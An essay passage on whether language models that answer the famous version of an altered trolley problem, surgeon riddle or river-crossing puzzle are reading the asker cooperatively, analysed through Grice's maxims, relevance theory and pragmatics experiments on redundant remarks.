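# Grice's maxims and altered dilemmas: is answering the famous version a cooperative reading?

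## Altered dilemmas and the charitable defence

The trolley problem is a thought experiment in moral philosophy that grew out of a 1967 article by Philippa Foot. In its best-known form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in which this story and its standard debate appear repeatedly. When a user changes one detail of the story, a model sometimes answers the well-known version instead. Some people regard this as a plain error, and others as a sensible guess at what the user meant to ask.

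cpldcpu (2024), in *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, offers a clear case. The reader is to imagine a trolley "hurtling down a track towards five dead people". A lever can divert it onto another track, where "one living person is tied up". Do you pull the lever?

In the standard problem, five people die if you do nothing and one dies if you pull the lever. In the altered problem, pulling the lever still kills one person, but nobody dies if you do nothing. Someone who would pull the lever in the standard problem to minimise deaths now has the same reason to leave it alone. Someone who would refuse because it is wrong to kill a bystander even to save others still refuses, and no longer has to let five people die to keep to that principle. The altered problem is therefore not a dilemma for either of them. A model can reach the right answer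 to it while answering the wrong problem. For example, a model that spends three paragraphs weighing five lives against one, and then declines to pull the lever, has answered the standard problem.

The famous version is the widely known wording of a dilemma or riddle, together with its standard answer or debate. An altered dilemma closely resembles a famous version, but someone has changed, added or removed a detail that affects the answer. Substitution means responding to an altered dilemma by answering the famous version without saying so. A flagged answer is one in which the respondent tells the asker which version they are answering and why, so it does not count as substitution.

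The collection alters its puzzles in several ways. One prompt keeps the farmer, wolf, goat and cabbage from the river-crossing puzzle but asks only how to get the goat across, which takes a single trip. Another asks for exactly 4 litres from a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, which is impossible. cpldcpu expects a model to solve each problem as stated, but reports that many models instead recognise the unmodified problem because it occurs so often in their training data. The collection's notes compare this to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for people's habit of applying a learned routine to a problem it does not fit. The notes also describe the prompts as trick questions. The changes are deliberate, which is not true of every odd prompt a chatbot receives.

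### The surgeon and his son

The second standard example is a riddle. In the usual wording, given by Morehouse (2022), a father and his son are in a car accident, the father dies, and the son goes to the emergency room, where the surgeon looks at him and says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" How can this be? The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle still works because many people picture a surgeon as a man. In the first of Morehouse's seven studies, over 70% of participants failed to reach the intended answer.

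Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, altered the riddle for a study published in July 2025. They stated outright that the boy's father is the surgeon, which leaves nothing to solve. Some models still gave the famous answer, that the surgeon must be the boy's mother, even though it contradicts what the asker wrote.

Another altered version is harder to classify. *On Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2025) describes a prompt in which a boy arrives at the emergency room after a car accident, and the surgeon sees him and says, "I can operate on this boy!" The prompt ends with the question "How is this possible?" OpenAI's model o3 answered firmly that the surgeon is the boy's mother. That answer does not contradict the text, but it does not explain why the surgeon can operate, since being the boy's mother is a reason why a surgeon could not.

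The Mount Sinai researchers also altered a well-known case from medical ethics, where the stakes are higher than in a riddle. In the original, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, but many of the models still recommended overriding their refusal. A clinician who described a real family and got that reply would have advice that didn't fit the family's situation.

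### The case for answering what was meant

The charitable defence is that substitution is a reasonable guess at what the asker meant, and most of its premises are true.

People mistype, drop words, and misremember stories they heard years ago. Much of a language model's usefulness comes from tolerating these slips and answering the question the person had in mind. When a message matches a famous riddle nearly word for word, except for one detail that makes the question pointless, the asker may have invented a pointless new question, or may have tried to repeat the old one and got it slightly wrong. The second explanation often looks more likely. Human readers behave similarly: they rarely check every word of a text they recognise, because they don't normally expect the other person to be setting a trap. People who type carelessly and still get useful answers have good reason to consider this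 behaviour a feature.

Readers made roughly this argument in the comments on Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing. One wrote that o3 had ignored the omissions in the riddle just as it ignores typos. Another suggested giving the model the original riddle with nearly every word misspelt, said it would still answer, and asked why it should treat "can" for "can't" any differently. Two admitted that they had taken the alteration for a typo themselves.

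That last admission is the best evidence in the thread, since it shows that at least some competent human readers make the same repair. But the repair is bigger than it looks, because restoring "can't" to Mollick's prompt does not bring back the famous riddle. The prompt still has no father in the car, no death, and no surgeon who says "he's my son", so a reader has to supply all of that from memory. With the version that states that the father is the surgeon, a defender has to suppose that the asker wrote a whole false statement by accident. The likelihood of a slip therefore varies a good deal between altered dilemmas, and the defence is strongest where the two texts differ by only a letter or two.

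At least one developer has treated substitution as a fault to correct. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), an article on Anthropic's standing instructions for its chatbot, reports that Claude was told to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word from the user's message before going on, to make sure it was "not dealing with a new variant". The instruction suggests that Anthropic saw enough deliberate variants, or enough embarrassment from them, to think the extra checking worthwhile. It does not refute the defence, because a company can be wrong about what its users mean, and Anthropic may have had testers and journalists in mind.

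### Grice on cooperation

The British philosopher Paul Grice developed a theory of what speakers mean, as distinct from what their words mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) starts by observing that talk is usually a joint activity with a shared purpose, however loose. Participants therefore expect each other to follow what he calls the cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point.

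Under this principle Grice places four groups of maxims. Quantity is to say as much as the purpose requires, and no more. Quality is to say nothing you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation is to be relevant. Manner is to speak clearly, briefly and in an orderly way. The maxims describe what people expect of one another, and Grice did not offer them as a code of etiquette. They are of interest because of what hearers do with these expectations.

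Davies (2000) gives an example in which one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't mention milk, but the hearer has no reason to think that the speaker has stopped cooperating, and so looks for a way in which the trip would be relevant. It would be relevant if there were no milk left and the speaker intended to buy some. The speaker can expect the hearer to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so the hearer concludes that this is what the speaker was conveying. Grice calls what a speaker conveys in this way, without stating it, an implicature.

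The maxims apply to answers as well as questions, and they can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the hearer wants, violating quantity, or say something without sufficient evidence, violating quality. Anyone who receives a garbled riddle is in a similar position. A confident answer to the famous version gives the asker plenty of information, but it relies on a guess about what the asker meant. One commenter on Mollick's essay preferred the more cautious response of saying that there seems to be an error and asking whether the person meant something different.

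### Cooperation is not the same as charity

Defenders of substitution tend to speak of a "charitable" reading, a word with its own history in philosophy. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. We cannot tell what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or the reverse. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, which tells us to interpret the speaker so that the speaker's beliefs come out coherent and, as we see it, mostly true. He thought interpretation could not begin without this assumption, so the principle has little to do with kindness. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, cites Davidson in connection with a stronger view, on which having a mind just is being interpretable against a background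 of rationality and truth.

Grice asks what a speaker meant by a particular remark, given the purpose of the conversation, whereas Davidson asks which overall reading makes the speaker's beliefs mostly true and coherent. In the milk example, the hearer satisfies Davidson's principle just by taking the speaker to believe, truly, that there will be a trip to the supermarket in five minutes. To infer that there is no milk, the hearer must also ask Grice's question of why the speaker said that now.

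The charitable defence draws on both Grice and Davidson. Like Grice, it aims to work out what the asker meant. Its reasoning sounds more like Davidson's: the words as written would make the asker look foolish, so we should choose a reading on which the asker is sensible. But Davidson's principle gives the defence little support in the actual examples. Nothing in the altered trolley problem is false or incoherent, since five corpses can lie on a railway track. The statement that the boy's father is the surgeon is consistent with the surgeon calling the boy his son, and the famous answer, "mother", would make that statement false. Charity in Davidson's sense would favour a repair if the text contradicted itself, as it might if the boy's only father died in the crash and then appeared in the operating theatre. Otherwise, the only oddity is that anyone would ask such an easy question. Explaining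 that is a matter for Grice, so the defence depends on his account.

### Reading, rereading and not reading

A further difficulty for the defence is that it depends on how the answer came about. An answer to an altered dilemma may reflect a literal reading, in which the changed detail is taken as stated; a reinterpretation, in which the detail registered but the conclusion was that the asker still meant the famous version; or a missed change, in which the detail never affected the processing that produced the answer. Reinterpretation and missed change can produce the same words, but only reinterpretation is charitable, because making allowances for a change requires noticing it.

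In a conversation shared from Mistral AI's chatbot Le Chat, the user writes that an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he cannot operate on his son. The chatbot replies that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and adds that the riddle challenges the assumption that the surgeon must be male. It is hard to see this as a considered correction of a typing error. The developer simonw (2025) gave the same prompt to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which first suggested that the boy has two fathers, the surgeon and "the man who died in the crash". The surgeon stayed male, as the prompt required, but the prompt mentions no crash and no dead man. Evidently a single answer can keep one altered detail and restore others from the famous version, so we may need to check each detail separately to see what the model missed.

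Grzankowski and colleagues think that the surgeon error arises when a model links the question too quickly to a learned answer, and they point to similar lapses in people. On this account the model misses the change, however forgivably. A defender might reply that the mechanism does not matter, because if nearly everyone who asks a riddle-like question wants the riddle's answer, giving that answer is statistically reasonable whether or not the model registered the change. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) consider this reply in *The Riddle Riddle*, after testing nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, on riddles altered to remove the trick. They answer that the models still do not evaluate the content to see whether a trick is called for. This is somewhat too strong, since the models gave trick answers to about half of the altered riddles and over four-fifths of the genuine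 ones, so the alterations evidently had some effect. But the main point holds against the charitable defence. Giving the famous answer whatever the asker writes might work on average, if slips are common enough, but it would not be an interpretation of what this asker said.

Even a genuine reinterpretation faces an objection based on Grice's maxims of quantity and relation, which can be called the relevance argument. Cooperative speakers include what the purpose of the exchange requires and leave out what is irrelevant to it, so a speaker who deliberately changes a detail in a familiar text means the change to matter. Answering the famous version is therefore uncooperative, because it ignores the detail the speaker chose to change.

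## How a changed detail comes to carry meaning

In the altered trolley problem, the asker states that the five people are dead but does not state that this should affect the answer. The relevance argument is an attempt to derive that unstated point from Grice's account of conversation.

Hearers often just sense what a speaker means, but Grice counts that meaning as a conversational implicature only if an argument could replace the intuition. In his opening example, one person asks how a mutual friend is doing in his job at a bank. The other replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison looks irrelevant unless the speaker thinks the friend is potentially dishonest, so that is what the speaker has conveyed.

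### The derivation for "dead"

Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature begins with a speaker who has stated something. Someone who poses a dilemma states very little, and mostly tells the reader to imagine a scene and then asks a question. Grice allows for this. He admits that he wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and that they need widening to cover attempts to influence or direct what others do. With that allowance, the reasoning runs as follows:

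1. The asker has described a trolley heading for five dead people and has asked whether you would pull the lever.
2. There is no reason to suppose that the asker is not cooperating.
3. The asker could not be cooperating in writing "dead" unless they thought that it had a bearing on whether to pull the lever.
4. The asker knows that the reader can see this, since the word is in plain view and its bearing is obvious.
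5. The asker has done nothing to stop the reader from thinking so.
6. The asker therefore intends the reader to think that the word bears on the question, or is at least willing to let the reader think it, and so has implicated it.

One of Grice's tests confirms that this conclusion is an implicature, because the asker can cancel it without contradiction. The asker could add, "It makes no difference that they're dead," which would be strange but consistent. Adding "They're alive" would contradict the description. So the asker states that the people are dead and implicates that this matters to the question. The charitable defence is therefore harder to make than it sounds, because a respondent who answers the famous version has missed a hint and also set aside part of the explicit description.

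The derivation so far applies the maxims only to the asker, and to show that substitution is uncooperative, we have to apply them to the reply too. Grice compares conversation to baking a cake with someone. If I am mixing the ingredients, I don't expect my helper to hand me an oven cloth, even though I may want one later. A careful discussion of five lives against one would be useful to someone who asked the famous version, but this asker has indicated that it matters that the five are dead, and a reply that treats them as living ignores that. This argument assumes that a cooperative respondent either takes account of what the asker has marked as relevant or explains why not. Few people would deny this assumption, and it leaves room for a flagged answer.

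The argument depends mostly on the claim that the asker could not otherwise be cooperating in writing "dead". But people might include a word for other reasons, such as to add colour, or write it by mistake. Experiments would also be needed to test whether readers actually reason this way.

### Quantity and relation

The natural maxim to cite for an extra word is the second maxim of quantity, that speakers should give no more information than the exchange requires. Grice doubted it as soon as he stated it. He considers the objection that giving too much information merely wastes time and does not breach cooperation. He answers that the excess may confuse people by raising side issues, and may mislead hearers who assume it has some particular point. Grice thus assumes, as the relevance argument must, that hearers look for a point in surplus detail, but he also warns that they can be wrong.

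Grice's other doubt about the rule against surplus information is that the maxim of relation already covers it. The linguist Horn, in *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, asks rhetorically what could make a contribution too informative, except material that isn't strictly relevant at that point. If all surplus information is irrelevant, a rule against irrelevance makes a separate rule against surplus unnecessary. Horn therefore combines the two into a single principle that speakers should say no more than they must.

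Other linguists treat informativeness and relevance as independent. Schwellenbach (2025) reviews the dispute in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* and argues for this view. She cites A. P. Martinich's observation that many over-informative remarks are still relevant. She also quotes Stephen Levinson, who treats relevance as a matter of timely help with the goals of an interaction, not primarily of information. She thinks the apparent overlap comes partly from Grice's wording. A contribution can be more informative than "required" only relative to some purpose, so his definition of quantity already appeals to relevance.

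The dispute affects how much the relevance argument proves. Suppose someone tells the standard trolley story but puts the five people in green coats. If quantity independently prohibited surplus information, the coats would breach it, and a reader would have to look for a way they changed the dilemma. That is too strong, because people add colour to stories all the time. If the argument rests on relation instead, the reader can ask whether the detail could affect the answer, as death could but green coats could not. Relation is therefore the better basis, because it limits the argument to details that affect the answer, which are the ones that make a dilemma an altered dilemma.

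Relying on the maxim of relation also makes the inference more ordinary. In the bank example, the speaker seems to break a maxim, and the hearer looks for a hidden thought to explain it. In another group of Grice's examples, nobody seems to break a maxim. A man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by conveys that the garage may well be open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant, but this doesn't puzzle the man. "Dead" works in the same way for someone who reads the altered problem as written. They can see immediately why the word would matter, so no maxim seems to have been broken.

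The word "dead" is a problem only for a reader who assumes the famous version. On that reading the word is false rather than surplus, because an asker who pictures five living people and calls them dead has described the scene wrongly. A reader can ignore a detail like a green coat and keep the famous dilemma intact, but has to delete "dead" to keep it here.

### Cheaper ways to ask for the famous version

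We can also support the argument by considering what the asker could have written instead. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. "Sang" would have been much shorter and meant nearly the same thing, so readers ask why the reviewer avoided it and conclude that something was badly wrong with the performance.

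Someone who wants the famous trolley problem can be similarly brief by naming it. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an experiment whose prompt begins "You know the Trolley Problem" and continues immediately with "Should I pull the lever?" The prompt also tells the model to give the number of people who will die, although it doesn't describe the tracks or anyone on them. The model has to infer those details from the name. Someone who writes out the whole story has therefore done more work than they needed to, and we can ask why.

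However, someone may have an innocent reason to write out the famous version instead of naming it. Himmelreich also tried a prompt that described the standard scenario in full, and one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, responded quite differently. It answered yes every time, whereas with the name alone it had answered yes in 14% of 100 trials and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%. A person who wants a clear answer to the famous version may therefore have good reason to write it out, and someone else may not know what it is called.

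Horn argues that a speaker who chooses a more complex expression over a simpler one always has a sufficient reason, but the reason varies. He cites a newspaper report on a training course for diplomats' spouses, which mentioned "four other male spouses". These men were husbands, and the phrase did not suggest otherwise. The reporter used it instead of "husbands" because the article was about spouses, most of whom were women.

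The length of a retelling is weak evidence that the asker wants something unusual, because people may also write out the story when they want a straight answer or don't know the problem's name. Those reasons don't explain why they would add the word "dead". Comparing the altered text with the same text without that word gives better evidence. Someone who wanted the famous version could have left the word out, which would have made the text shorter and clearer.

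Two linguistic principles seem to support this reasoning. According to Horn's, which he first set out in 1984, when two expressions cover the same cases, the shorter or more established one tends to go with the typical case and the longer one with untypical cases. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests the ordinary method, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something roundabout. Green's review of Levinson's 2000 book *Presumptive Meanings* gives Levinson's version of the principle: "What's said in an abnormal way, isn't normal". For example, if someone refers to a "cuboid block", we infer that it is not strictly a cube.

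Neither principle fits the trolley case very well. "Five people" and "five dead people" do not cover the same cases, so they are not the sort of pair Horn has in mind. On Grice's theory, an implicature that depends on wording should disappear when the speaker makes the same point in other words. But the suggestion that their deaths matter remains if we replace "five dead people" with "five corpses" or "five people who died yesterday". It comes from the unusual situation rather than from any unusual language.

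Levinson's other principles are more useful here. One is that we take a simple description to refer to a stereotypical example. This explains why people who tell the standard problem don't mention that anyone is alive. In the altered prompt, the five are described as dead and the one as "living", a word that is unnecessary in the standard version. The contrast between the two words is hard to explain if the asker was thinking of six living people.

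*Presumptive meanings*, another review of the book, by Bultinck, describes how Levinson settles conflicts between inferences. Levinson starts with what the words entail and adds inferences from stereotypes last, only if they are compatible with everything already in place. The stereotype that trolley victims are alive is incompatible with "dead", so it is not added. But Bultinck also notes that Levinson's theory covers only default inferences, which do not rely on specific assumptions about the context. The theory supports taking the five people to be dead, but it does not cover the further inference that the asker is departing from a familiar story, because that depends on the reader knowing the story.

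### Relevance theory and the most accessible reading

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, reject the need for a cooperative principle or maxims and start from how people allocate attention. A remark is more relevant when it yields more worthwhile conclusions and takes less effort to process. Anyone who addresses an audience creates what Wilson and Sperber call a presumption of optimal relevance. The audience may expect the remark to be worth processing, and to be the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences.

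*Outline of relevance theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 1994) gives the example of someone who has decided to stay at home if it rains. Looking out of the window, this person would find "It's raining" more relevant than "It's raining and there's grass on the lawn". Both lead to the conclusion that they will stay at home, but the grass takes extra effort to process and contributes nothing. On the famous reading of the dilemma, "dead" is at best an idle detail like the grass. If the dilemma is read literally, that one short word changes what is at stake in pulling the lever, so it has a large effect for little extra effort.

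A defender of substitution can also draw on the theory. According to Wilson and Sperber, hearers try out interpretations in order of accessibility and stop at the first one that satisfies their expectations. An interpretation gains some initial plausibility from coming easily to mind, because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to make the intended reading easy to reach. For many readers, the famous version comes to mind most easily. The defender can add that speakers are responsible for preventing misreadings they can foresee, so an asker who really meant corpses should have made that clear.

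The asker made the change clear, as one of Wilson and Sperber's examples helps to show. A speaker says that a football team gathered round its coach, meaning the vehicle. If the speaker can foresee that the hearer will think of the trainer first, the speaker should say "bus" instead. The altered trolley problem already contains the equivalent of "bus", because its wording states the changed detail. A hearer who still pictures the trainer after hearing "bus" has not followed the path of least effort to a satisfactory interpretation, because a satisfactory interpretation has to fit the words.

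However, the presumption of relevance allows for limits on the speaker's abilities, and Wilson and Sperber accept that a speaker may fail to think of the best wording at the time. The presumption therefore does not guarantee that people choose the words that would have served them best, and the asker may have misworded the question.

### Added words, replaced words and missing requirements

"Dead" is an added word, and other kinds of alteration engage the maxims differently. In the usual riddle about feathers and steel, the two weigh the same. cpldcpu's collection includes the question "Which is heavier, 1 kilogram of feathers or 1 pound of steel?" This version replaces one unit with another, so it has no extra words for the reader to explain using the maxim of quantity. The maxim of relation does apply, because the units are directly relevant to a question about weight. The reader has very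 little to infer and only has to read "pound" literally.

Sometimes the wording of an altered puzzle is evidence that the asker intended the change. In a well-known puzzle, four people must cross a bridge at night, but it holds only two at a time. In one altered version it holds all four, so they can walk across together. The text also specifies how fast they move "when four people cross together", where the usual wording has two. A writer would be unlikely to make the same change in two sentences by accident.

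A missing requirement is the hardest case for the relevance argument. The river-crossing prompt that asks only about the goat still includes the wolf, the cabbage and the rules about what will eat what. Under the first part of the maxim of quantity, an asker who wanted to know how to move all three would have had to say so, because the question as written doesn't require it. Levinson's principle "What isn't said, isn't," which Green gives, also fits this case.

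But the second part of Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to say no more than needed, favours the other side. If the asker cares only about the goat, as the literal reading assumes, the wolf is still worth mentioning because it is the threat, but the cabbage is surplus. A defender of the famous reading can reasonably say that the cabbage suggests the asker means the famous puzzle, though that reading has to treat the question as incomplete.

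The literal reading still seems better, because for Grice the purpose of the exchange determines what is required, and the question is the clearest evidence of that purpose. Puzzle setters also often include details they want the solver to disregard, which is a reason not to infer too much from a detail's presence and to rely instead on whether it can affect the answer.

cpldcpu also includes a version in which a man and a sheep want to cross a river in a boat that can carry both of them. It has no wolf and no cabbage, so a defender cannot point to leftover details, although cpldcpu reports that most of the models tried still produced needlessly complicated crossings.

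| Alteration | Example | What the asker would have done wrong if they meant the famous version | Maxim engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | "five dead people" | Included a word that misdescribes the scene | Relation, with the second part of quantity if it is a separate maxim |
| Replaced word | "1 pound of steel" | Given the wrong unit | Relation |
| Missing requirement | Only the goat has to cross | Left out most of the task | First part of quantity, with the second part pulling the other way |

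### What the asker must intend and know

Apart from the general presumption that the asker is cooperating, the argument seems to need these premises:

- The asker made the change deliberately.
- The asker expects the reader to notice it.
- The asker knows the famous version.

Grice's example of excess information shows why the change must be deliberate. Someone asks whether a thing is true, and the speaker replies that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such-and-such. If the hearer thinks the speaker is rambling, they may begin to doubt that the speaker is so sure. If they think the speaker gave the extra detail deliberately, they may take it as an indirect way of conveying that the matter is controversial. The words are the same in both cases, but the speaker implicates something only if the excess is deliberate. Likewise, if the asker used the word "dead" by mistake, they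 implicated nothing with it, and the derivation cannot begin.

Trick questions are a problem for the expectation that the reader will notice the detail. cpldcpu chose alterations that models tend to overlook, and a person who sets a trap hopes, if anything, that the detail will go unnoticed. Grice's definition of an implicature is somewhat less strict than the premise in the list, because the speaker only has to think that the hearer can work out the implicature. A tester does think that a competent reader could spot the word, since otherwise the test would be unfair. It is harder to say that the tester has done nothing to stop the reader from drawing the conclusion, because the familiar story around the word is there to distract them.

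Someone who asks a trick question may therefore not be implicating that the altered detail matters. But the detail is still part of what the tester said, and the correct answer depends on it, so a model that answers the famous version has answered a different question. The uncertainty about what the tester implicated also does little to support the defence that the model was reading cooperatively, because if the tester is not cooperating in Grice's sense, there is no cooperative intention for a charitable reading to recover.

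The argument holds even if the asker does not know the famous version. The word "changed" can suggest otherwise, because only someone who knows a story can deliberately change it. But a person who has never heard of the trolley problem could invent the scene with five dead people and a lever, meaning every word and changing nothing. The derivation for "dead" would still apply, since none of its steps mentions the famous version. The same is true of a clinician who describes parents who have agreed to a transfusion for their child, without ever having come across the textbook case in which the parents refuse.

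The speaker and hearer need to know the original only for an additional implicature, that this is not the usual problem. Grice requires them to share the background knowledge on which an implicature depends, and to know or assume that they share it. If both know the standard trolley problem, the asker can use "dead" to signal that this version is different. An asker who has never encountered the standard problem can't signal that, but can still imply that the people being dead matters to the answer.

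The relevance argument is therefore better stated without assuming that the speaker changed a detail. A speaker who deliberately includes a detail that affects the answer means it to count. Stated this way, the argument applies to more people than the charitable defence, which works only for askers who know the famous version, because nobody can intend to ask a question they have never encountered.

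### Relevance does not settle the answer

Even if its premises are granted, the argument shows only that a detail bears on the question, not how it does. Grice points out that there may be several ways to explain what a speaker said while still assuming they are cooperating. The implicature is then a disjunction of those explanations, and the list may be open-ended. A person who puts corpses on the track may be testing whether the reader notices that pulling the lever saves nobody, asking whether we owe anything to the dead, or making a joke about philosophers. The detail matters in each case, but a good reply to the joke would not be a good reply to the question about the dead.

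In other altered puzzles, even the yes-or-no answer remains open. In the paradox of the unexpected hanging, a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on a weekday the following week and that the day will surprise him. The prisoner argues that no day could. In cpldcpu's version, the executioner tells him the day on Monday, he hangs on Friday, and the reader is asked whether the execution was a surprise. The announcement clearly bears on the question. One reader may say no, because the prisoner had known for four days, and another may say yes, because he could not have predicted on Sunday what he would hear on Monday. cpldcpu concedes that the question leaves room for interpretation. The relevance argument rules out an answer that ignores the announcement, but it gives no reason to prefer either of these readings.

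## How people and models treat extra detail

The relevance argument assumes that hearers expect a detail the speaker includes to have a point. Grice supported this assumption with examples, and psychologists' later experiments support a narrower version of it.

### Paying the cashier

People who shop for groceries pay for them, so there is normally no reason to mention that someone did. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested what readers infer from such a remark. They wrote 24 short stories about routine activities. In one, John comes home with his groceries and talks to his roommate Susan about the trip. Susan then tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often they thought John pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other readers saw the story without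 Susan's remark, which gave a baseline.

Readers who saw the remark gave lower ratings than the other group, which suggests they did not simply ignore the surplus detail. They seem to have reasoned that Susan would mention the payment only if John could not be relied on to pay.

Kravtchenko and Demberg ran three versions of the experiment, each with 700 people, and changed only how Susan makes the remark. The figures are averages across the stories.

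| Form of the remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

An exclamation mark might suggest surprise by itself, so the second version is a useful check. "Oh yeah, and" doesn't sound surprised but shows that Susan meant to mention the payment, and its effect was nearly as large. When nothing marked the remark as intended, the effect was about half as large or less. Readers apparently overlook an unnecessary remark more easily when it might be idle talk.

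Two controls make it unlikely that readers were reacting to the mere mention of an activity. In one, readers first learned that John is usually broke and doesn't normally pay, and the remark with the exclamation mark then made little difference to the ratings (48.0 without it, 45.7 with it). In the other, Susan said that John got some apples, which a listener could not have taken for granted, and this didn't lower the ratings of how often he buys apples.

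Readers disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In a 2023 follow-up study, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg asked people to explain their ratings. In about 46% of the explanations, people took the activity to be unusual for that person, and in about 39% they just described what people normally do. Some readers invented a reason for the oddity. In one story, an acquaintance remarks that Mary, a journalist, ate at a restaurant, and one reader suggested that she sometimes goes to restaurants only to interview people. So the inference is common, but it is not strange for a hearer not to draw it.

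### What the cashier has to do with the trolley

"Living", the word for the one person on the other track, is a closer match to "he paid the cashier" than "dead" is. The famous version doesn't need "living" because readers already assume it, but nobody would have assumed "dead". A reader who missed "dead" should therefore find "living" a strange thing to specify, and might go back to see why it is there. A reader who noticed "dead" will find "living" natural, just as readers who knew that John was broke saw nothing odd in the news that he paid. The asker has in effect given the reader two chances to notice the change. However, the prompt doesn't stress either word, so the smallest of the three effects is probably the best guide to how many readers "living" would alert.

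The experiments also show which assumption readers give up when a remark seems pointless. Many of Kravtchenko and Demberg's readers gave up the assumption that John pays like everybody else, which made Susan's remark worth making, rather than deciding that Susan was a bore. In a more extreme case, from an earlier study by Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015), someone throws marbles into a pool and reports that "some of the marbles sank". Readers frequently supposed that physics was working abnormally, since "some" suggests "not all".

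Substitution, or answering the famous version of a dilemma instead of the altered one, keeps the background assumption and discards what the asker wrote. Human readers would sooner revise their assumptions about physics than conclude that the speaker had chosen the wrong word. People who defend substitution as the way a sympathetic human would read need to explain this difference.

Their best answer is probably that a famous text creates stronger expectations than general knowledge does. Some evidence suggests that an introduction can change what readers expect. Rohde, Futrell and Lucas (2021) introduced a character called Mary as someone who never does things the way you would expect. When Mary then chopped carrots, readers got through the sentence faster if she used a shovel than if she used a knife. The opening of the trolley problem may instead prepare readers for the usual story. That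 would explain why they miss a change, but it would not make the mistake a reinterpretation.

### The same stories given to language models

In *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner*, Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg (2024) gave the 24 stories to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. They asked each model for a rating and a short explanation.

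None of the models drew the inference reliably. The remark produced no significant change in their ratings, and the averages for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 moved slightly in the wrong direction, from 94 to 97 and from 88 to 95. In their explanations, the models often took the remark as further evidence that the activity was normal, reasoning that if somebody says Mary ate at the restaurant, she presumably eats at restaurants. Human readers rarely argued this way. The reasoning suits an observation, but it ignores that somebody thought the remark worth making.

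Kurch and colleagues then showed the models two worked examples before each story, and GPT-4 seemed to learn from them. Its average rating fell from 96 to 84 when the remark was present, and about two-thirds of its explanations treated the activity as unusual, a higher share than in people's explanations. But when they replaced one of the examples with a story in which the remark was not redundant, GPT-4's ratings no longer differed reliably between redundant and ordinary remarks. It had apparently relied more on the form of the examples than on what they illustrated.

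The models knew what people do in shops and restaurants, since they rated the activities as highly typical when the remark was left out. When Kurch and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether remarks like Susan's contained anything redundant, it picked out the right information in 18 of the 24 stories, and in all 24 when the question presupposed that something was redundant. But it did not treat the redundancy as a clue without being asked.

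This is a problem for the charitable defence, because Kurch and colleagues gave their models a simple opportunity to ask why a speaker had said something, and the models mostly didn't take it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might do better. *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a short report on models up to GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, tests a different inference, from words such as "some", so it doesn't settle whether newer models do better here. In its results, only GPT-4.1 became clearly more sensitive to such a word when the conversation made it relevant. But its discussion credits that success to GPT-4o, so the report is weak evidence about either model.

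### Redundant words that do a job

Experiments on how people describe objects seem to count against Grice's maxim of quantity. In *Do Speakers and Listeners Observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (2006), Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira found that speakers gave more description than they needed almost a third of the time. Listeners rated these longer descriptions no worse than concise ones. But in a further experiment, listeners' eye movements suggested some confusion, so people may register the extra detail without minding it.

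When there is only one cup on a table and someone asks for "the red cup", hearers don't look for a hidden point in the word "red". Degen and colleagues explain why in *When Redundancy Is Useful* (2020). Their model assumes that words are imperfect guides to objects, so a listener may hesitate over which thing a speaker means by "cup". Adding "red", though strictly unnecessary, makes the listener more likely to pick the right one. The model also predicts that speakers will add colours more readily than sizes, because people can judge whether something is red more reliably than whether it is big.

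These results give a further reason not to treat every extra word as a hint. If an extra word already serves an ordinary purpose, hearers have no reason to look for another. Kravtchenko and Demberg similarly question whether helpful adjectives are redundant at all. They chose remarks like Susan's partly because such remarks take the speaker some effort and have no obvious use.

The word "dead" doesn't seem to serve an ordinary purpose of this kind. Readers can already tell the two groups apart because five people are on one track and one is on the other.

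### When nobody chose the detail

In all of these experiments, the hearer had reason to think that someone had chosen to mention the detail. According to the relevance argument, this is why the detail counts. The best test of that claim is to keep the words the same and change what people believe about how the words were chosen. In *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) did this with a well-known experiment from the psychology of judgment.

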